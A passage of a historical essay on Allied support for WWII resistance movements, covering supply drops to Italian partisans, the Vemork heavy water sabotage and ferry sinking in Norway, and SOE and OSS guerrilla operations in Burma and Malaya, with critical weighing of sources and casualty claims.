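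Weather is a less convincing excuse for the early failures. No. 1 Special Force itself later blamed a shortage of aircraft in August and September. Several liaison officers also reported clear nights in September, though a clear night over an Alpine dropping ground is weak evidence of conditions at an airfield hundreds of miles away. When Roseberry blamed the weather for the lack of drops to the Ossola, Pizzoni did not believe him. Weather mattered more as winter came on.

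From the end of 1944 SOE favoured bands in the north-east over those in the north-west, including Piedmont, when distributing supplies. This could also look political, but according to Cacciatore SOE did it because the Germans would retreat through the north-east. The Rome agreement gave Piedmont the largest share of the money, which suggests the Allies were not trying to deprive the movement of support where it was strongest.

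Cacciatore set out to defend the British and relied heavily on their files. But the most useful of those files are private complaints by people who thought Britain was treating the partisans badly and had no reason to invent excuses for it. Catalano's documents come mainly from the CLNAI, so they are better evidence of how the partisans saw Allied policy than of why the aircraft went elsewhere.

Scarce aircraft and the priority given to Yugoslavia therefore explain the autumn shortage better than a plan against the left does. The Allies can still be faulted for abandoning people they had encouraged to fight. Selborne told Churchill that he had followed instructions in calling on the Italians to fight, and that it was unfair to drop them "like a hot potato" when they had no way to retreat.

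## Norway: the sabotage of heavy water at Vemork

The best-known act of sabotage in occupied Norway took place in February 1943, when ten men used about ten pounds of explosive to wreck the equipment that made heavy water at Vemork, an industrial site in the mountains about 65 miles west of Oslo. SOE had trained the men and the RAF had flown them in, but all ten were Norwegian. The raid required far fewer supplies than the Italian partisans, who needed hundreds of tons.

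### Why the Allies wanted to stop production

Heavy water is water made with deuterium, a form of hydrogen about twice as heavy as the ordinary kind. It slows the neutrons that uranium atoms release when they split. Slow neutrons are better at splitting further atoms, so heavy water can help keep a chain reaction going in a reactor. The Allies feared that Germany would use such a reactor to make plutonium for an atomic bomb. Their own scientists were working towards a bomb, so they had reason to suspect that German physicists were too.

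A ton of ordinary water contains no more than 150 grams of heavy water, and separating it takes a great deal of electricity. *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995) explains that Norsk Hydro could collect it as a by-product. Norwegian hydroelectric power was cheap, and at Vemork the company already ran the world's largest plant for splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen.

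Early in 1940 a French intelligence officer negotiated the removal of Norsk Hydro's whole stock of heavy water, 185 kilos. A few weeks later the Germans invaded and captured the plant. Hydro's *1943*, part of the company's own history, puts output at 100 kilos a month by the start of 1942. The Germans then demanded more, and when the management protested, they arrested the managing director, Bjarne Eriksen, and sent him to a concentration camp.

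Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, and his colleague Robert Döpel thought a chain reaction would need about five tons of heavy water and ten tons of uranium metal, according to *Piles of piles* (2020). At 100 kilos a month, producing five tons of heavy water would take more than four years. British intelligence knew a lot about Vemork but very little about the research in Germany. When the British decided in April or May 1942 to stop production, they did not know whether the heavy water was for a bomb or for something more modest.

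There were five operations:

| Date | Operation | Force | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 1942 | Grouse, the advance party | 4 Norwegians | none |
| 19 November 1942 | Freshman, the glider raid | 34 men in two gliders, towed by two bombers | 41 soldiers and airmen |
| 27–28 February 1943 | Gunnerside, the raid on the plant | 9 Norwegians | none |
| 16 November 1943 | American bombing | 173 bombers | 21 Norwegians |
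| 20 February 1944 | Sinking of the ferry *Hydro* | 3 Norwegians | 14 Norwegians and 4 Germans |

### The advance party and the gliders

Jens-Anton Poulsson and three other men parachuted onto the mountain plateau about 30 kilometres from the plant. They were to report on the weather and the German defences, and then guide in a force of British soldiers. *Audacious Raids* (Desplat, 2020), a talk based largely on SOE's files, describes their march. They had too much equipment to carry at once, so each man made two journeys with about 30 kilos on his back. A day's food was a quarter of a slab of dried meat and fat, four biscuits, a handful each of flour and groats, and a little butter, cheese, sugar and chocolate. Poulsson fell through the ice twice. The party had trouble with its radio and did not make contact with London until November.

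Planners estimated that 12 to 15 soldiers could destroy the plant, and sent two parties of 15 in case one failed. Each party had its own glider and two pilots to fly it. Bombers would tow the gliders about 400 miles from Scotland by night, which nobody had tried before. The Norwegians would mark the landing ground with lights and a radio beacon and lead the soldiers to Vemork. Afterwards the soldiers were to head for Sweden in groups of two or three.

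One bomber came within about two kilometres of the lights, but cloud hid them. Its tow rope iced up on the way back, and its glider crashed near the coast. The other bomber and its glider both crashed. The Germans tortured some of the survivors and killed them all. On the day Poulsson's party landed, the German high command had ordered its troops to execute captured saboteurs.

The failure also alerted the Germans, who strengthened the plant's defences. Poulsson's party, now codenamed Swallow, stayed on the plateau and kept transmitting. The men mixed moss into their food until they managed to hunt reindeer around Christmas.

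### Gunnerside

SOE next chose Joachim Rønneberg, an explosives instructor in its Norwegian company, who picked five men to go with him. They flew out in January 1943 but could not find Swallow and had to return. In mid-February they landed by parachute about 25 kilometres from the right place, and snowstorms delayed them for five nights before they could join Swallow.

About 20 German soldiers lived at the plant, two sentries guarded the suspension bridge leading to it, and mines lay along the water pipes. Local contacts advised Rønneberg to mix with the night shift and kill the sentries. He refused because he expected the Germans to shoot the Norwegian workers who saw it. A scout found a place where the party could climb down into the gorge, cross the river and reach an unguarded railway track on the other side.

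One group covered the barracks while the other headed for the cellar. Rønneberg and a companion crawled in through a cable tunnel, and others broke in through a window. They fixed about 4.5 kilos of explosive to the 18 cells used for the last stage of concentrating the heavy water. Rønneberg swapped the two-minute fuses for 30-second ones to be sure of hearing the explosion. Before he lit them, a Norwegian workman asked for his glasses, which were hard to replace in wartime, and Rønneberg hunted for them. After the explosion, a German came out of the barracks with a torch, looked around and went back in.

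The explosion destroyed the cells and about 500 kilos of heavy water. Nobody had fired a shot. Five of the men skied to Sweden in 18 days, and the rest stayed in Norway. SOE estimated that the plant would be out of action for eight to twelve months, but it was producing again after about five.

### The bombing and the ferry

By then the Germans had improved security so much that SOE thought another raid too risky. The deputy chief of the British air staff doubted that bombing would work either, because the concentration cells were a small target in a cellar. The American bombers badly damaged the factory, the power station and the pipelines, and also hit Rjukan, the town further down the valley. Swallow reported that Vemork was "completely destroyed", but the cells were almost untouched. Even so, the Germans decided to give up production there and send their remaining heavy water to Germany.

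The shipment had to cross Lake Tinn on a railway ferry called the *Hydro*. Knut Haukelid, one of the Gunnerside men who had stayed behind, recruited two local men and went aboard with them the night before it sailed. A guard found them but accepted their story that they were workers looking for somewhere to sleep. They left 8.5 kilos of plastic explosive in the bottom of the ship, with alarm clocks as timers. The ferry sank the next morning in water about 430 metres deep. Most of its drums held only weakly concentrated heavy water, and the cargo contained the equivalent of about 500 kilos of pure heavy water.

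### Who supplied what

Before the flight, SOE trained the Gunnerside men on dummy machinery, supplied their radios and made up the charges. A bedding manufacturer in London sewed sleeping bags to Rønneberg's instructions. The raiders wore British uniforms because they hoped the Germans would blame Britain and spare the local population. The German commander in Norway, General von Falkenhorst, did attribute the attack to men from Britain.

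Norwegians supplied most of the information about the target. Leif Tronstad, a chemistry professor who had advised Norsk Hydro on the heavy water plant, escaped to Britain in 1941. He proposed the raid and helped plan all the operations. He told Rønneberg where to find the lavatory key in case the party needed to lock up a guard. Contacts at the plant, above all the engineer Jomar Brun, sent photographs and sketches to London. Einar Skinnarland, who had grown up nearby and had relatives working at Vemork, reached Britain on a coastal steamer, and SOE sent him back as an informant, according to Weapons and Warfare. Norwegians also sheltered the parties and told them about the latest changes to the guard.

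The explosive would have been the easiest to replace. Norwegians had built dams and tunnels for power stations for decades, so a local group could probably have found ten pounds of it. Aircraft were harder to do without, but agents also entered Norway by sea and from Sweden. A plant worker might have set off a charge without help from abroad. But he would have had trouble escaping, and the Germans would have had little reason to blame anyone but Norwegians.

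The ferry attack comes closest to showing what Norwegians could do with less help, because it needed no new team from Britain. But SOE had trained Haukelid, and London ordered the attack. He also had a radio link that Swallow had kept open for more than a year.

Inside information would have been much harder to replace. The main building was seven storeys high and 100 metres long, and without that information the raiders could have blown up the wrong machines. Rønneberg doubted that any other sabotage operation in Europe had such good intelligence. The American crews knew where the plant was and had far more explosive, but could not get it into the cellar.

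It is less certain that only Norwegians could have carried out the raid. The glider troops died before they could attack the plant, so their failure does not show whether they could have destroyed it. Escaping would have been harder. Rønneberg's group were expert skiers in their own country, yet they took ten days longer than planned to reach Sweden and had no food left at the end.

### A raid without a mass movement

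Two successful parachute drops landed all ten men on the plateau, whereas arming a force of 10,000 would have taken well over a hundred drops. The raiders depended on knowing exactly where to place the explosive, as did the French saboteurs who disabled factories with small charges.

The saboteurs needed help only from a small circle of people who could keep a secret. A larger movement around Rjukan might have made the raid more dangerous by attracting more police and informers. Gunnerside is therefore little evidence of how many Norwegians were willing to fight, and it did not arm those who were.

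### Milorg's caution

Milorg, the main Norwegian military resistance organisation, was trying to build that larger movement. It began in May 1941 as an attempt to bring scattered groups together. Meanwhile, SOE was sending in its own agents and carrying out raids, and the Germans retaliated against Norwegians. Coldspur writes that these reprisals alarmed Milorg, which decided to stay fairly passive and prepare to help an invading army once Germany began to lose.

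It had good reason to wait. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Secret Alliances and Silent Sabotage*, the historian Tony Insall says that Hitler had 400,000 troops in Norway, more than the country's 250,000 able-bodied men. The second figure looks low for a population of about three million, but an open rising would still have been hopeless. Many resisters expected an Allied landing, and the Allies let them go on hoping. Churchill wanted to invade, but his senior generals thought it impractical.

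SOE and Milorg had partly different aims. A small party could attack a factory and leave for Sweden, while Milorg's members had homes and families in Norway and needed to survive until the end of the war. Rønneberg's refusal to kill the sentries on the bridge shows that he shared some of their concern.

In the spring of 1942 the British and the Norwegian authorities in London set up a joint committee to settle such disputes. By October SOE had officially stopped acting independently. That month four SOE men parachuted in north of Oslo to train Milorg members to kill informers. They were to act only on decisions made by the resistance leadership in Norway.

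*The special operations executive in Norway 1940-1945* (Herrington, 2004) was the first detailed academic study of SOE's work in the country. The bookseller Akademika lists a chapter of the later book as "Direction, Separation and finally Partnership", which fits this course of events. Milorg also became more active. In August 1944 it formed its own sabotage squad in the Oslo area, having sometimes relied on a communist group for such work.

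After the Normandy landings, Norwegian resisters attacked railways to delay German troops leaving for the Continent. Eisenhower's headquarters estimated that resistance cut the flow from four divisions a month to less than one. The headquarters had a stake in SOE's success, both when it made this estimate and when it praised SOE in France. The Germans also needed ships to move those troops, and Allied attacks at sea must have caused some of the delay.

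### Supplies by sea and through Sweden

Supplies reached Norway by sea as well as by air. Norwegian crews sailed from Shetland in fishing boats, with machine guns hidden in oil drums, to deliver agents and stores. They lost several boats before they received three submarine chasers, and lost none afterwards. According to Irregular Warfare Initiative, a single SOE operation in northern Norway received about 24 tons of weapons and equipment in 1942, roughly what aircraft delivered to all of France that year.

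Sweden offered a land route, but its police did not always cooperate. WWII Norge's *Erik Gjems-Onstad* tells of a young Norwegian who crossed the border in February 1941 to offer technical plans to the British. The Swedish police arrested him and held him for a few days. In Stockholm the Norwegian legation showed no interest, but Major Malcolm Munthe at the British legation asked him to go back to Norway and work there. He agreed, but the police arrested him again in March.

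The Gunnerside men had an easier time two years later. They took off their uniforms, told the Swedish guards they were refugees and went to a refugee camp. From there they got three days' leave in Stockholm. The British legation helped them, and they bought equipment for their next operation before flying to Scotland on a civilian mail plane. Sweden later gave the Norwegian resistance training and supplies of its own.

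Neutral Sweden could give the Norwegian resistance some of the help a sponsor would otherwise provide, while the Dutch had no neutral neighbour. But the Swedes could close the route whenever they chose, and the British had little power to stop them.

### How much the sabotage mattered

The Germans had stopped trying to build a bomb before the first attack on Vemork, so the delay there is very unlikely to have prevented a German victory, although Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* suggests that it may well have.

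By 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016). That account is sympathetic to Heisenberg, but Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled much the same advice in his memoirs. He wrote that Germany dropped the project by the autumn of 1942, after the physicists told him to expect nothing for three or four years. Even with enormous resources, the United States did not have a bomb ready until July 1945.

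The Germans kept a smaller project to build a reactor, which they hoped might power submarines. The sabotage probably had some effect on this project. Njølstad and colleagues cite Brun's calculation that Germany received about 2.5 tons of heavy water from Vemork and might have had twice as much without the Allied attacks. That would have been about five tons, the amount Heisenberg and Döpel thought they needed. The Germans would still have had to find ten tons of uranium metal, and their largest experiment at Leipzig used less than one ton. The project also had low priority, and Allied bombing disrupted the laboratories.

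Insall also argues that the raids convinced the Germans that heavy water was the right approach and so kept them from trying something more productive. But the Germans had chosen heavy water before the first raid. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) also disputes that the choice was a scientific mistake. It argues from German documents that they gave up graphite, the main alternative, because of material shortages and wartime priorities. The raids may have encouraged the Germans to persist, but there is little sign that they were about to change course.

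The British could not know most of this in 1942, and with so little information about German research it was reasonable to attack the one source of heavy water they could reach. The later bombing and the sinking of the ferry, which together killed 39 people, are harder to justify, because from the spring of 1943 the British increasingly believed that Germany did not expect to have a bomb in time to use it in the war.

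In the 1995 volume, Ole Kristian Grimnes quotes a British intelligence analysis from November 1944 in which analysts still found it "extremely difficult to form a definite opinion" about the purpose of German atomic research. This casts doubt on Olav Njølstad's claim, in his introduction to the same volume, that the operations ended Allied fears of a German bomb for good. The Allies' continuing uncertainty is the best defence of sinking the *Hydro*, although its cargo contained only about a tenth of the heavy water that Heisenberg thought he needed for a chain reaction.

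## Burma and Malaya: guerrillas with and without air supply

The raid on Vemork needed only two parachute drops, but the guerrilla forces that SOE and OSS raised in Burma numbered several thousand men, fought for months and relied on aircraft for their weapons, ammunition and some of their food. In Malaya, a communist-led army lived in the jungle for three years before the Allies sent it many supplies.

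### Detachment 101's first two years

Detachment 101, the OSS unit in north-east India, started in the spring of 1942 with 21 men, according to the bookseller Hive's description of a history of the unit. Its first orders came from General Joseph Stilwell, the senior American commander in the region, who wanted it to attack the roads and the railway leading to the Japanese-held airfield at Myitkyina in northern Burma.

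The men of OSS Detachment 101 first had to build their own radio, because northern Burma was 200 to 500 miles from their base and no small portable set then available could transmit that far. William Peers, who was the unit's second commander and so was describing his own men's work, calls the radio crude in *Intelligence Operations of OSS Detachment 101* but says it worked well. OSS later used it as the model for a series of sets.

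The first commander, Lieutenant Colonel Carl Eifler, was eager to show Stilwell results. In 1942 and 1943 he sent parties deep into Burma with little experience and poor intelligence, and ARSOF History describes almost all of these early missions as total disasters. Bases in the northern hills did better, and by the end of 1943 the detachment had six. Each had trained a small group of Kachins, a local hill people, to guard it and to carry out simple sabotage and small ambushes. Kachin agents sent reports by runner to the bases, which radioed them to India.

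### Why the Kachins joined

Kachins had served in the colonial army before the war. Many were already hostile to the Japanese, who had burned villages and killed civilians in the hills, but they needed American support to leave their fields and fight. The Americans paid their recruits, sometimes in silver or opium because paper money bought little in the hills. SPYSCAPE's *How a US Paymaster Ran OSS Spies Behind Enemy Lines in WWII* describes how the detachment's finance officer, Major George Gorin, funded the Kachin groups. The detachment's medical staff treated villagers as well as guerrillas, and one navy surgeon, James Luce, also commanded a guerrilla area.

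Radios and aircraft made American promises believable. A base could radio India for medicine, money or rifles, and when an aircraft dropped them, the villagers could see that the strangers had powerful friends. Aircraft also took promising recruits to India for three to five months of training. Most learned to send Morse at 25 to 45 words a minute, and some then parachuted back into Burma to work alone.

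SOE was recruiting in the same hills through Operation Dilwyn, which began in March 1943 and relied on prominent Kachins such as Major Shan Lone. Lieutenant Colonel Cumming of SOE later maintained that OSS had built its network on SOE's goodwill, according to SOE in Burma's *General Slim & Lt.Col. Cumming* (2019). He was defending his service, but the claim is plausible because SOE had given up at least one of its Kachins, Lazum Tang, to help the Americans.

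### From 3,000 guerrillas to 10,000

In the winter of 1943–44 Stilwell's Chinese troops began to advance towards Myitkyina. Stilwell told the detachment to expand its guerrilla force to about 3,000 and gave it the arms, ammunition, people and aircraft to do so. If this worked, he would approve a force of 10,000.

The guerrillas helped most as scouts. In May 1944 two companies of Kachins screened the American and Chinese column that was heading for the airfield. One scout, so weak from a snake bite that he had to ride a horse, led the troops along old, unused trails, and the column surprised the Japanese. The detachment's agents had also been in and out of the town and estimated the garrison at about 300. Prisoners later put the number at 275.

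This report was accurate, but the Allies did not take the town quickly. On 17 May two Chinese battalions mistook each other for the enemy and both suffered heavy casualties, and according to ARSOF History the same thing happened the next day. The Japanese rushed in reinforcements and held Myitkyina until August.

By then the detachment had organised guerrillas about 100 miles further south, and that autumn it reached its greatest strength. It had seven battalions around Lashio, each able to operate independently, and about 2,500 men north of Mandalay. Others watched a gap of more than 250 miles between the Allied armies and fought off several Japanese probes, which small bands armed for occasional ambushes could not have done.

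Aircraft also gave the guerrillas firepower that they could not have carried. An agent would choose a landmark that a pilot could recognise, such as a bridge or a large tree, and report the distance and bearing from it to a Japanese store hidden under the jungle canopy, so that pilots could bomb the store without seeing it. The Japanese guessed that someone on the ground was directing the attacks and began to shoot any Kachin who came near their stores, so the detachment had to suspend the method for a time. Later, agents and pilots carried matching photographs with a grid printed over them, and an air strike usually followed within 20 to 30 minutes of a message.

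Detachment 101 had far longer to prepare than the OSS groups in France, most of which had only weeks. It is hard to tell how much air supply contributed to its growth, because the weapons and Stilwell's army arrived in the same winter, and Kachins had better reason to join once an Allied force was coming to drive the Japanese out. The detachment had little to do with the decisive fighting, most of which the British Fourteenth Army did further south. The military history site EUCMH (2020) describes the detachment's part in the final battle as minor.

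### The Karens wait for a radio

The Karens, who lived in the hills of eastern Burma and in the Irrawaddy delta, had also fought beside the British in 1942. Hastily trained Karen levies and a company of regular soldiers held up the Japanese on the Mawchi road for as long as a week. When the British retreated to India, Major Hugh Seagrim stayed behind in the hills with some of these men.

SOE parachuted a party of Karens into the hills in February 1943 to find Seagrim. SOE in Burma (2020) reports that there were too few aircraft that May and June, the monsoon followed, and the party did not receive a radio until October. Two British officers joined the party that autumn and winter. By April 1944, according to the same paper, SOE's Calcutta office was receiving reports that the Japanese had arrested the teams. Seagrim had surrendered to stop Japanese reprisals against Karen villagers, and the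 Japanese executed him.

The Karens were willing to help throughout, but for most of 1943 they had no way to ask for arms. After a radio and more British officers arrived, the Japanese destroyed the mission before it could receive enough weapons to fight. The limited outside help may have left the Karens worse off than if they had received none, because it gave the Japanese a reason to search the villages.

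### Operation Character

SOE's organisation in South-East Asia, which used the cover name Force 136, nearly had to stop working in Burma in December 1944. General William Slim, who commanded the Fourteenth Army, thought it produced too little for its resources and compared badly with OSS, and he apparently recommended ending its work there. Cumming went to see him on 30 December and won him over. Slim gave Force 136 a list of roads and railways to watch, and asked it to consider raising the Karens when his army came near their hills.

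The plan that followed allowed for 5,500 guerrillas in the whole of Burma, but Force 136 had about 20,000 at its peak. Between January and August 1945 it issued 18,574 weapons, 5.7 million rounds of ammunition and nearly 37,000 grenades. The RAF flew in about 885 tons of stores on more than 1,000 sorties. That was about a twelfth of the weight that France received, but there was nearly one weapon for every guerrilla, with about 310 rounds each.

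The largest operation, Character, was in the Karen hills. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconquest of Burma 1944–45* reports that about 110 British officers and NCOs, with over 100 men from Burma's various peoples, mobilised as many as 12,000 Karens across 7,000 square miles. Some officers came in Jedburgh teams that had recently arrived from Europe. The preparatory drops delivered about 3,000 weapons, enough for about a quarter of the 12,000 Karens.

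Not all the levies needed a gun at once. Asia Media Centre's *The Foe with Fearless Eyes* explains that mobile levies ambushed the Japanese, while static levies guarded their own villages and stopped the enemy from taking food and shelter. Volunteers often came forward before there was anything to give them. SOE in Burma (2022) quotes the papers of a Captain Bennett, whose team spent nearly a week in the house of a Karen timber-company employee. More than a hundred villagers came to volunteer. Even after four planeloads of weapons arrived, the group was not ready to begin.

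In April 1945 Slim's troops were racing for Rangoon and needed to reach the town of Toungoo before a Japanese division could block the road there. The Karens attacked the division as it came down through the hills. Slim later said they had delayed it for seven days, which let his forces reach Toungoo first. He described nearly 12,000 levies "armed and fed from the air". Colin Mackenzie, the head of Force 136, quoted this when asking for money on the Karens' behalf, but Slim had been a severe critic only a few months earlier, so his praise deserves some weight.

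The British took Rangoon in early May 1945, but tens of thousands of Japanese were still trying to retreat through the Karen country. On 27 June an officer at Force 136's forward headquarters wrote that about 70 officers and 8,000 armed levies in Burma were facing about 40,000 Japanese. He complained that the army had lost its initiative since taking Rangoon (SOE in Burma's *Sitrep Force 136 in Burma 27 June 1945* (2022)). Lieutenant Colonel Tulloch also insisted that continued pressure from the army would have freed the hills three months sooner. The complaint was a little unfair, because Slim's divisions had just advanced about 800 miles.

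The villagers suffered because of the delay. Mackenzie reported that the Japanese had burned village after village, killed people of all ages and taken every animal they could find. The fighting had prevented both the last harvest and the new sowing, and he expected a famine. The air drops had made the Karens formidable guerrillas, but they still could not protect farms scattered over 7,000 square miles.

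### How many Japanese did they kill?

Both services claimed to have killed many more Japanese than they lost themselves. The table sets some of these claims beside the losses on the Allied side:

| Force and period | Japanese dead claimed | Own dead | Claimed ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detachment 101, whole war | 5,400 | 365 | 15 to 1 |
| Detachment 101, last three months | 1,200 | 300 | 4 to 1 |
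| Detachment 101, everything before that | 4,200 | 65 | 65 to 1 |
| Force 136, Operation Character | 11,874 | about 400 | 30 to 1 |

The first row comes from The Christian Science Monitor's *Wreaking Havoc Behind Enemy Lines*, which counts 27 Americans and 338 tribesmen killed. The second comes from Peers and covers a final operation in the Shan States, where about 3,000 men had orders to seize a Japanese escape route to Thailand. He gives both numbers as minimums. The third row is the first minus the second.

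A ratio of 65 to one is hard to believe, even though guerrillas who ambush and run should lose fewer men than guerrillas who have to take a road. Either the detachment failed to record many Kachin deaths in the earlier years or it claimed to have killed too many Japanese, and it probably did both. ARSOF History puts the detachment's total losses at only about 200, which cannot be right if Peers's figure for the last three months is correct.

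The magazine Armchair General reports a claim of 5,447 Japanese killed and another 10,000 wounded or missing. The figure for wounded and missing is less reliable, because guerrillas who had left the scene could hardly know how many Japanese were missing. Stilwell doubted the count of the dead. In a much-repeated story, a Kachin answered him by emptying out a tube of dried ears and telling him to divide the number by two.

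Counting was a general problem in the jungle. Peers found that Kachin reports of enemy strength were almost always about three times too high. After instructors stressed this in training, the reports became about three times too low, and they were not reliable until the last winter of the campaign. The same bodies could also be counted twice. *Race and Resistance in Burma, 1942–1945* (1986) mentions a case in which the US Army, OSS and SOE all used levies in one area of northern Burma without knowing about each other.

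Force 136's claims have rather better support, because some of the figures come from the army. The letter of 27 June quotes the Twelfth Army's count of Japanese killed since 28 May, which was 1,835 by regular forces and 1,790 by clandestine ones. Its writer attributed 95 per cent of the clandestine kills to Force 136. He wanted to stop his headquarters from taking his staff and aircraft, and said openly that SOE should get due credit. But he also invited his superiors to quote the figures, which he said he had checked with the army that day. The army presumably had to rely on Force 136 for reports of deaths deep in the hills.

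If Force 136 killed about 1,700 Japanese in that month, most of Character's 11,874 must have died at other times. Many probably died in July, when the Japanese trapped west of the Sittang river tried to break out through the Karen country. The army accepted that SOE killed more Japanese than the army did in July, according to SOE in Burma's *Rewarding Rebuilding Force 136 Recognition of Sacrifice and Heroism* (2021). By then the Japanese were starving, which helps to explain the ratio of 30 to one but makes it harder to separate deaths from guerrilla bullets from those caused by hunger, disease or air attack. A total of several thousand seems safe, but nobody could have known the exact number.

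After the surrender, two Japanese generals, Kimura and Honda, described other effects. Their troops had to hunt the parachutists, which left less time for training and digging trenches. The Japanese stopped moving small parties, strengthened the guards on their dumps and found it harder to get supplies from an increasingly hostile population. The generals also reported equipping their men with captured British arms. They were writing for the victors, but they were describing an area near Moulmein where Force 136's operations were fairly small, so the disruption in the Karen hills was probably greater.

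### Arming Aung San's movement

Force 136 also wanted to arm people who had recently sided with the Japanese. Aung San, a Burmese nationalist, had helped the Japanese invade in 1942 and now commanded the Burma National Army (BNA), which the Japanese had set up. He had also joined the secret Anti-Fascist Organisation (AFO), in which communists and other nationalists were preparing to turn on the Japanese. His followers had killed many Karens in 1942, so Force 136 was proposing to arm both sides of a recent ethnic conflict.

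Officials who were preparing to restore colonial government objected. In February 1945 Admiral Lord Louis Mountbatten, the Supreme Allied Commander in South-East Asia, settled on a compromise. *The War Against Japan*, the official British history (Kirby, Roberts and colleagues, 1969), records his ruling that Force 136 could not arm the AFO or any other political body as an organisation, but could, with his approval, give weapons to limited numbers of their members. The distinction mattered to officials, but AFO members who received weapons still belonged to the organisation.

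Slim had already told Cumming in December that he wanted the nationalist troops to change sides. He would be satisfied if they did to the Japanese even part of what they had done to his supply lines in 1942. The BNA rose around 27 March, although Force 136 had tried to make it wait until the Fourteenth Army was closer to Rangoon. Mountbatten argued that suppressing the nationalists by force would tie down more troops and delay the return of normal government. The War Cabinet let him go ahead but did not want the nationalist leaders to think Britain regarded them as liberators. It also warned him against creating a Burmese version of Greece's EAM–ELAS.

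Aung San arrived at Slim's headquarters in mid-May, wearing a uniform like a Japanese major-general's. He said he represented a provisional government and had nearly 7,000 men. The BNA depended less on British weapons than the Karens did, because the Japanese had equipped it. Slim offered rations to units that were fighting the Japanese and accepted British command. Aung San agreed and also asked for modern equipment.

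Kirby and colleagues consider the BNA of little or no operational value by then, because Rangoon had fallen and two Japanese armies had already scattered. According to the Force 136 letter of June, however, the army was using about 5,000 BNA and AFO men as a forward screen. They were fighting many of the army's actions, and it counted the Japanese they killed among its own successes. The writer enjoyed belittling the army, but he had no reason to exaggerate the work of troops whose successes were not credited to Force 136. The BNA probably came too late to have much effect on the capture of Rangoon and was more useful in the following two months.

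### Malaya without a radio

The Malayan People's Anti-Japanese Army (MPAJA) began with a little British help. SOE trained 150 Chinese guerrilla leaders and put them into occupied Malaya before Singapore fell in February 1942, according to a summary of SOE papers in the National Archives of Singapore's *WO 203/3844*. Survivors of Dalforce, a Chinese volunteer unit that had helped defend Singapore, joined them. The guerrillas collected weapons that retreating British, Indian and Australian troops had left on the battlefields.

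After that the guerrillas relied on the Chinese population. Japanese troops had massacred thousands of Chinese men after taking Singapore, so the guerrillas easily found sympathisers. The Malayan Communist Party controlled both the MPAJA and a civilian organisation, the Malayan People's Anti-Japanese Union. Farmers on the edge of the jungle supplied food, money and warnings of Japanese patrols. The worst danger was the party's own leader, Lai Teck, who was secretly working for the Japanese. In September 1942 the Japanese surprised a meeting of senior communists and guerrilla commanders near Kuala Lumpur and killed many of them, but the movement survived.

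A few British soldiers also survived with the guerrillas' help. Freddie Spencer Chapman, who had stayed behind to carry out sabotage, had no radio or other way to reach the Allies, but the MPAJA treated him as Britain's representative, according to Military Wiki. In 1943 John Davis and Richard Broome of Force 136 arrived by submarine, and around the end of the year they reached an agreement with the communists. The MPAJA would serve under Mountbatten's command in return for training and supplies (National Library Board (2004)).

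For more than a year, Britain could not keep its side of the agreement because Davis and Broome could not tell their headquarters in Ceylon about it. They had a radio but no suitable generator until agents built a human-powered one from bicycle parts, and they got through in February 1945 (National Library Board, 2005). Before then, headquarters knew so little about the MPAJA that it needed another mission, codenamed Carpenter, to confirm in late 1944 that guerrillas were fighting in Johore, the state next to Singapore.

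Before 1945, the MPAJA guerrillas did more to keep Force 136's officers alive than Force 136 did for them, so Kirby and colleagues give it too much credit when they write that it fostered the MPAJA throughout the occupation. *Intelligence Cooperation between the Kuomintang Agents and British SOE in Singapore-Malaya, 1942–1945* (Guo, Ho and Ling, 2025) describes how the Japanese military police broke up a separate intelligence network, run with agents of the Kuomintang, the Chinese nationalist party, and captured its leader, Lim Bo Seng, who died in prison.

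### What the drops changed

The radio made it possible to arrange airdrops, and Force 136 then expanded quickly in Malaya:

| | Early 1942 to February 1945 | February to August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Grew from a few hundred; no reliable total | About 7,000 |
| Weapons | Left on the battlefield or captured | About 2,000 more from Force 136 |
| British link | A handful of officers without a working radio | About 300 liaison staff, with radios |
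| Activity | Small attacks on patrols, police and informers | Training and preparation for an Allied invasion |

The guerrillas handed in about 5,500 weapons after the war. Even if those included every weapon Force 136 had sent, at least 3,500 came from somewhere else. The MPAJA may have acquired some of these after the Japanese surrender, when it took over many police stations. Still, it had probably armed a large part of its force before the first airdrop.

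The MPAJA could do much less with those arms than its leaders said. It claimed to have killed 5,500 Japanese during the occupation. The Japanese put their own losses to the guerrillas at about 600 killed and wounded, and those of the local police at about 2,000. They may have undercounted, but the higher police figure fits the way the MPAJA fought, since policemen in small posts were much easier targets than Japanese troops. The guerrillas were a nuisance to the Japanese but never seriously threatened their hold on Malaya.

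Malaya is therefore clear evidence that a guerrilla army could survive without a sponsor, but weaker evidence of what the same army could have done with one. Force 136 wanted the MPAJA to hold back until British troops landed on 9 September 1945, but Japan surrendered on 15 August. The roughly 125,000 Japanese in Malaya were also better fed than those in Burma and were not in retreat. With more weapons, the guerrillas might have started a rising that the Japanese could crush before any help arrived.

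The change in northern Burma is better evidence of what supply added, because the Kachins and the hills were the same before and after. At the end of 1943 Detachment 101's bases could protect themselves, collect intelligence and lay small ambushes. A year later the detachment had battalions that could block a Japanese advance. Abandoned equipment could not have armed 10,000 men or kept them supplied with ammunition. Some of the recruits joined because Stilwell was advancing, but without guns they would have been of little use to him in battle.

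### Promises and weapons after the war

Britain never formally promised the Karens a separate state, though many of them believed their service had earned British protection. In October 1945 Mackenzie asked for 500,000 rupees to help rebuild the communities that had supported Force 136, four-fifths of it for the Karen hills. The sum equalled five weeks' pay for the levies at their peak, at about five rupees a week for each man. The money never came, but the Karens received gallantry medals, sixty shotguns for village headmen and brass tablets for some of their churches. Burma became independent in 1948, and within about a year Karens were fighting its government. In Malaya the British kept their promise of training and supplies, but the wartime agreement left the country's political future open, and the communists wanted an independent republic.

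The British tried to buy back the weapons in both countries. In Burma they offered Aung San's men a gratuity and a chance to join the regular army. By 24 August 1945 they had examined 1,508 of them in the delta but collected only 550 arms, and the local commander had heard that others had gone into hiding. In Malaya about 6,000 guerrillas accepted payment, paraded to receive British campaign ribbons and handed in their guns. The Malayan Communist Party kept its organisation and a hidden stock of weapons, and in 1948 used both to begin a war against the British that lasted until 1960.

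## Money: parachuted francs, gold sovereigns and local loans

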